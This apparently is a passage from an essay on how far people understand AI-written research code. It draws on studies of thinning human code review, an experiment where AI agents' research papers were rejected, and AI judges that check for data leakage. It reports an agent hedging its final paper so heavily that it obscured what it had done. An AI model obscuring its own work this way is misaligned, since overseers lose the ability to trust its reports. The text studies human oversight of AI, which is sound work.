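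Anthropic's figure that AI wrote more than 80% of merged code doesn't measure how much of that code people understood, and it covers far more than experiments. The company has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its AI model Claude generates it. As of August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. In that work, Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the work without understanding it.

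Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One researcher's remark can't show what is typical. If others work this way, they can't have much of a program model, although they may understand the experiment well because they chose it.

The most detailed record of review under pressure comes from a business-software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They first reached this target in the tenth month. By then, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and review had changed as follows.

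| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before. A reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, so silent approval doesn't prove that they failed to understand the code.

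The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reassuring for customer-support software, which people use every day and may complain about. It would be much less reassuring for experiments, because a low reported error is unlikely to make anyone reverse a change.

Records from open-source projects differ on how much people review AI-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that a falling share of agents' merged pull requests on GitHub had no human review, but they contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers approved more and commented less over time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But according to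 *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

These studies may disagree partly because they count different activities as review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports that people often steer the agent rather than independently check its code. A developer who thinks it is fine to choose genes using everyone's diagnosis won't correct that mistake through more rounds of steering.

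### Working code that didn't answer the question

Another kind of evidence comes from giving an agent a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took one research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables change in character.

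Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and additional computing power for experiments. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People helped with practical matters, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents, and asked for a more readable final draft, but did none of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

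The reviewers' main objections would still apply even if every line of code did what the agents intended. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the agent had picked the main traits by hand and that one of its measures might be circular.

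This suggests that an agent can get the engineering right and the experiment wrong, and that people with a good situation model can notice when this happens. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew far more about the experiments than most people who review a pull request. They also graded papers, not code, so we can't tell what they would have understood from the code or whether they would have noticed a leak that the paper didn't mention.

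The study is also limited because it covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help. They repeated the experiment on tables with another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model.

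The agents also received reviews from AI tools, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But the tools listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Africa found the final paper so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Someone relying on that paper would have had trouble forming a situation model.

Even a clear paper may describe a different experiment from the one in the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives instructions for an AI judge that checks AI-run research for leakage and misused measures. The judge receives the original task, the finished paper, the code and the logs, and has to find out whether the program used test data for training or tuning. Without the code, a judge couldn't tell if a paper on the cancer example falsely said that the selection took place separately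 in each fold.

AI reviewers may be good at finding such mismatches. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the papers' code and finding discrepancies. These are individual comments about existing scientific papers, so we can't infer from them how often an AI reviewer would find a leak in another AI's experiment. But they suggest that AI could help a human reviewer with cross-referencing, if the human reads its objections critically.

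### Two predictions about reviewers

The studies of ordinary code suggest two ways a reviewer could form a one-sided understanding of an AI-written experiment. Both are inferences, and no one has tested them on machine-learning code.

One possibility is that line-by-line review gives reviewers a program model but no understanding of the program's purpose. A pull request shows which lines changed, and in machine-learning code it takes effort to keep track of a tensor's shape and what each library call does. A reviewer who didn't plan the experiment may use up her attention on these details and approve the cancer program because `train` and `test` don't overlap. Pennington's professionals also understood control flow better than function until they had a change to make. However, they hadn't chosen the program or the task, while someone reviewing a colleague's experiment often knows what it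 is about.

The other prediction is that a reviewer who reads the agent's summary will accept its account of the program's purpose without checking it against the code. For example, "Selects the 20 most informative genes and estimates the error by tenfold cross-validation" describes the faulty program correctly but makes it sound careful. Brooks expected readers to fit the code to their first hypothesis, and some of White's students read the AI's explanation and hardly looked at the code. But a summary could also help a good reviewer by showing him what to check and leaving him more time to check it.

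These are the two kinds of weak comprehender that Pennington described. Here the agent's summary takes the place of the variable name that gave some readers a wrong idea of what the program did. The second kind seems more likely where reviewers are overloaded, as they probably were at He's company, because reading a summary is the quickest way to decide. The first seems more likely for a conscientious reviewer from another team. Both could occur in the same company, or in the same person on different days.

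### A study that could decide between them

A test would need programs whose faults differ in what a reader must know to find them. Researchers could have an agent write a set of short experiments, each of which reports one number, and prepare three versions of each:

- a sound version
- a version with a mechanical fault, such as a loop that covers only nine folds while the last line still divides by ten
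- a version with a leak, such as choosing the genes before the loop

Machine-learning practitioners who had not seen the programs would review a mixture of them in a realistic amount of time. They would get only the code for some programs, and the code with a truthful summary by the agent for others. For a few of the leaking programs, the summary would contain the false claim that the genes were selected within each fold. After each review, with the code and any summary out of sight, the reviewers would write down what the number estimates and which people's data influenced the choice of genes.

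| If this prediction is right | Mechanical fault | Leak | Explanation of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line review gives no purpose | Reviewers with only the code usually find it | They usually miss it | Poor |
| A summary replaces checking | Reviewers with a summary find it less often than those without | They usually miss it | Fluent, but repeats any false claim in the summary |

If reviewers with only the code found the leaks and explained the numbers well, that would count against the first prediction. The second would be wrong if a summary improved people's explanations without making them miss more faults. The predictions could both be right, since they concern different conditions. To learn which condition is closer to normal practice, researchers could let another group use the summaries however they liked and record whether they opened the code, in what order and for how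 long.

The study would have to be larger than most experiments on comprehension. If reviewers found half the leaks without a summary and 30% with one, researchers would need about 90 reviews of leaking programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person did two of these reviews in each condition, the study would need roughly 45 people.

Companies could collect similar evidence from their own projects. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a completed piece of AI research and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. A team that didn't understand the work well enough would have to stop developing it until they did. The researchers know of no published safety rules for advanced AI that make continued development depend on such evidence.

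Their proposed standard demands more knowledge of the program than of its results. Contributors would need a deep understanding of the design, implementation and process, but only "good familiarity" with the key findings and analysis. A team could explain every line of the cancer program without realizing that its estimate was worthless, although an auditor might count the order of selection and testing as part of the process the team must understand. Auditors could reduce this risk by asking every team what its main number is meant to estimate and which data influenced it.
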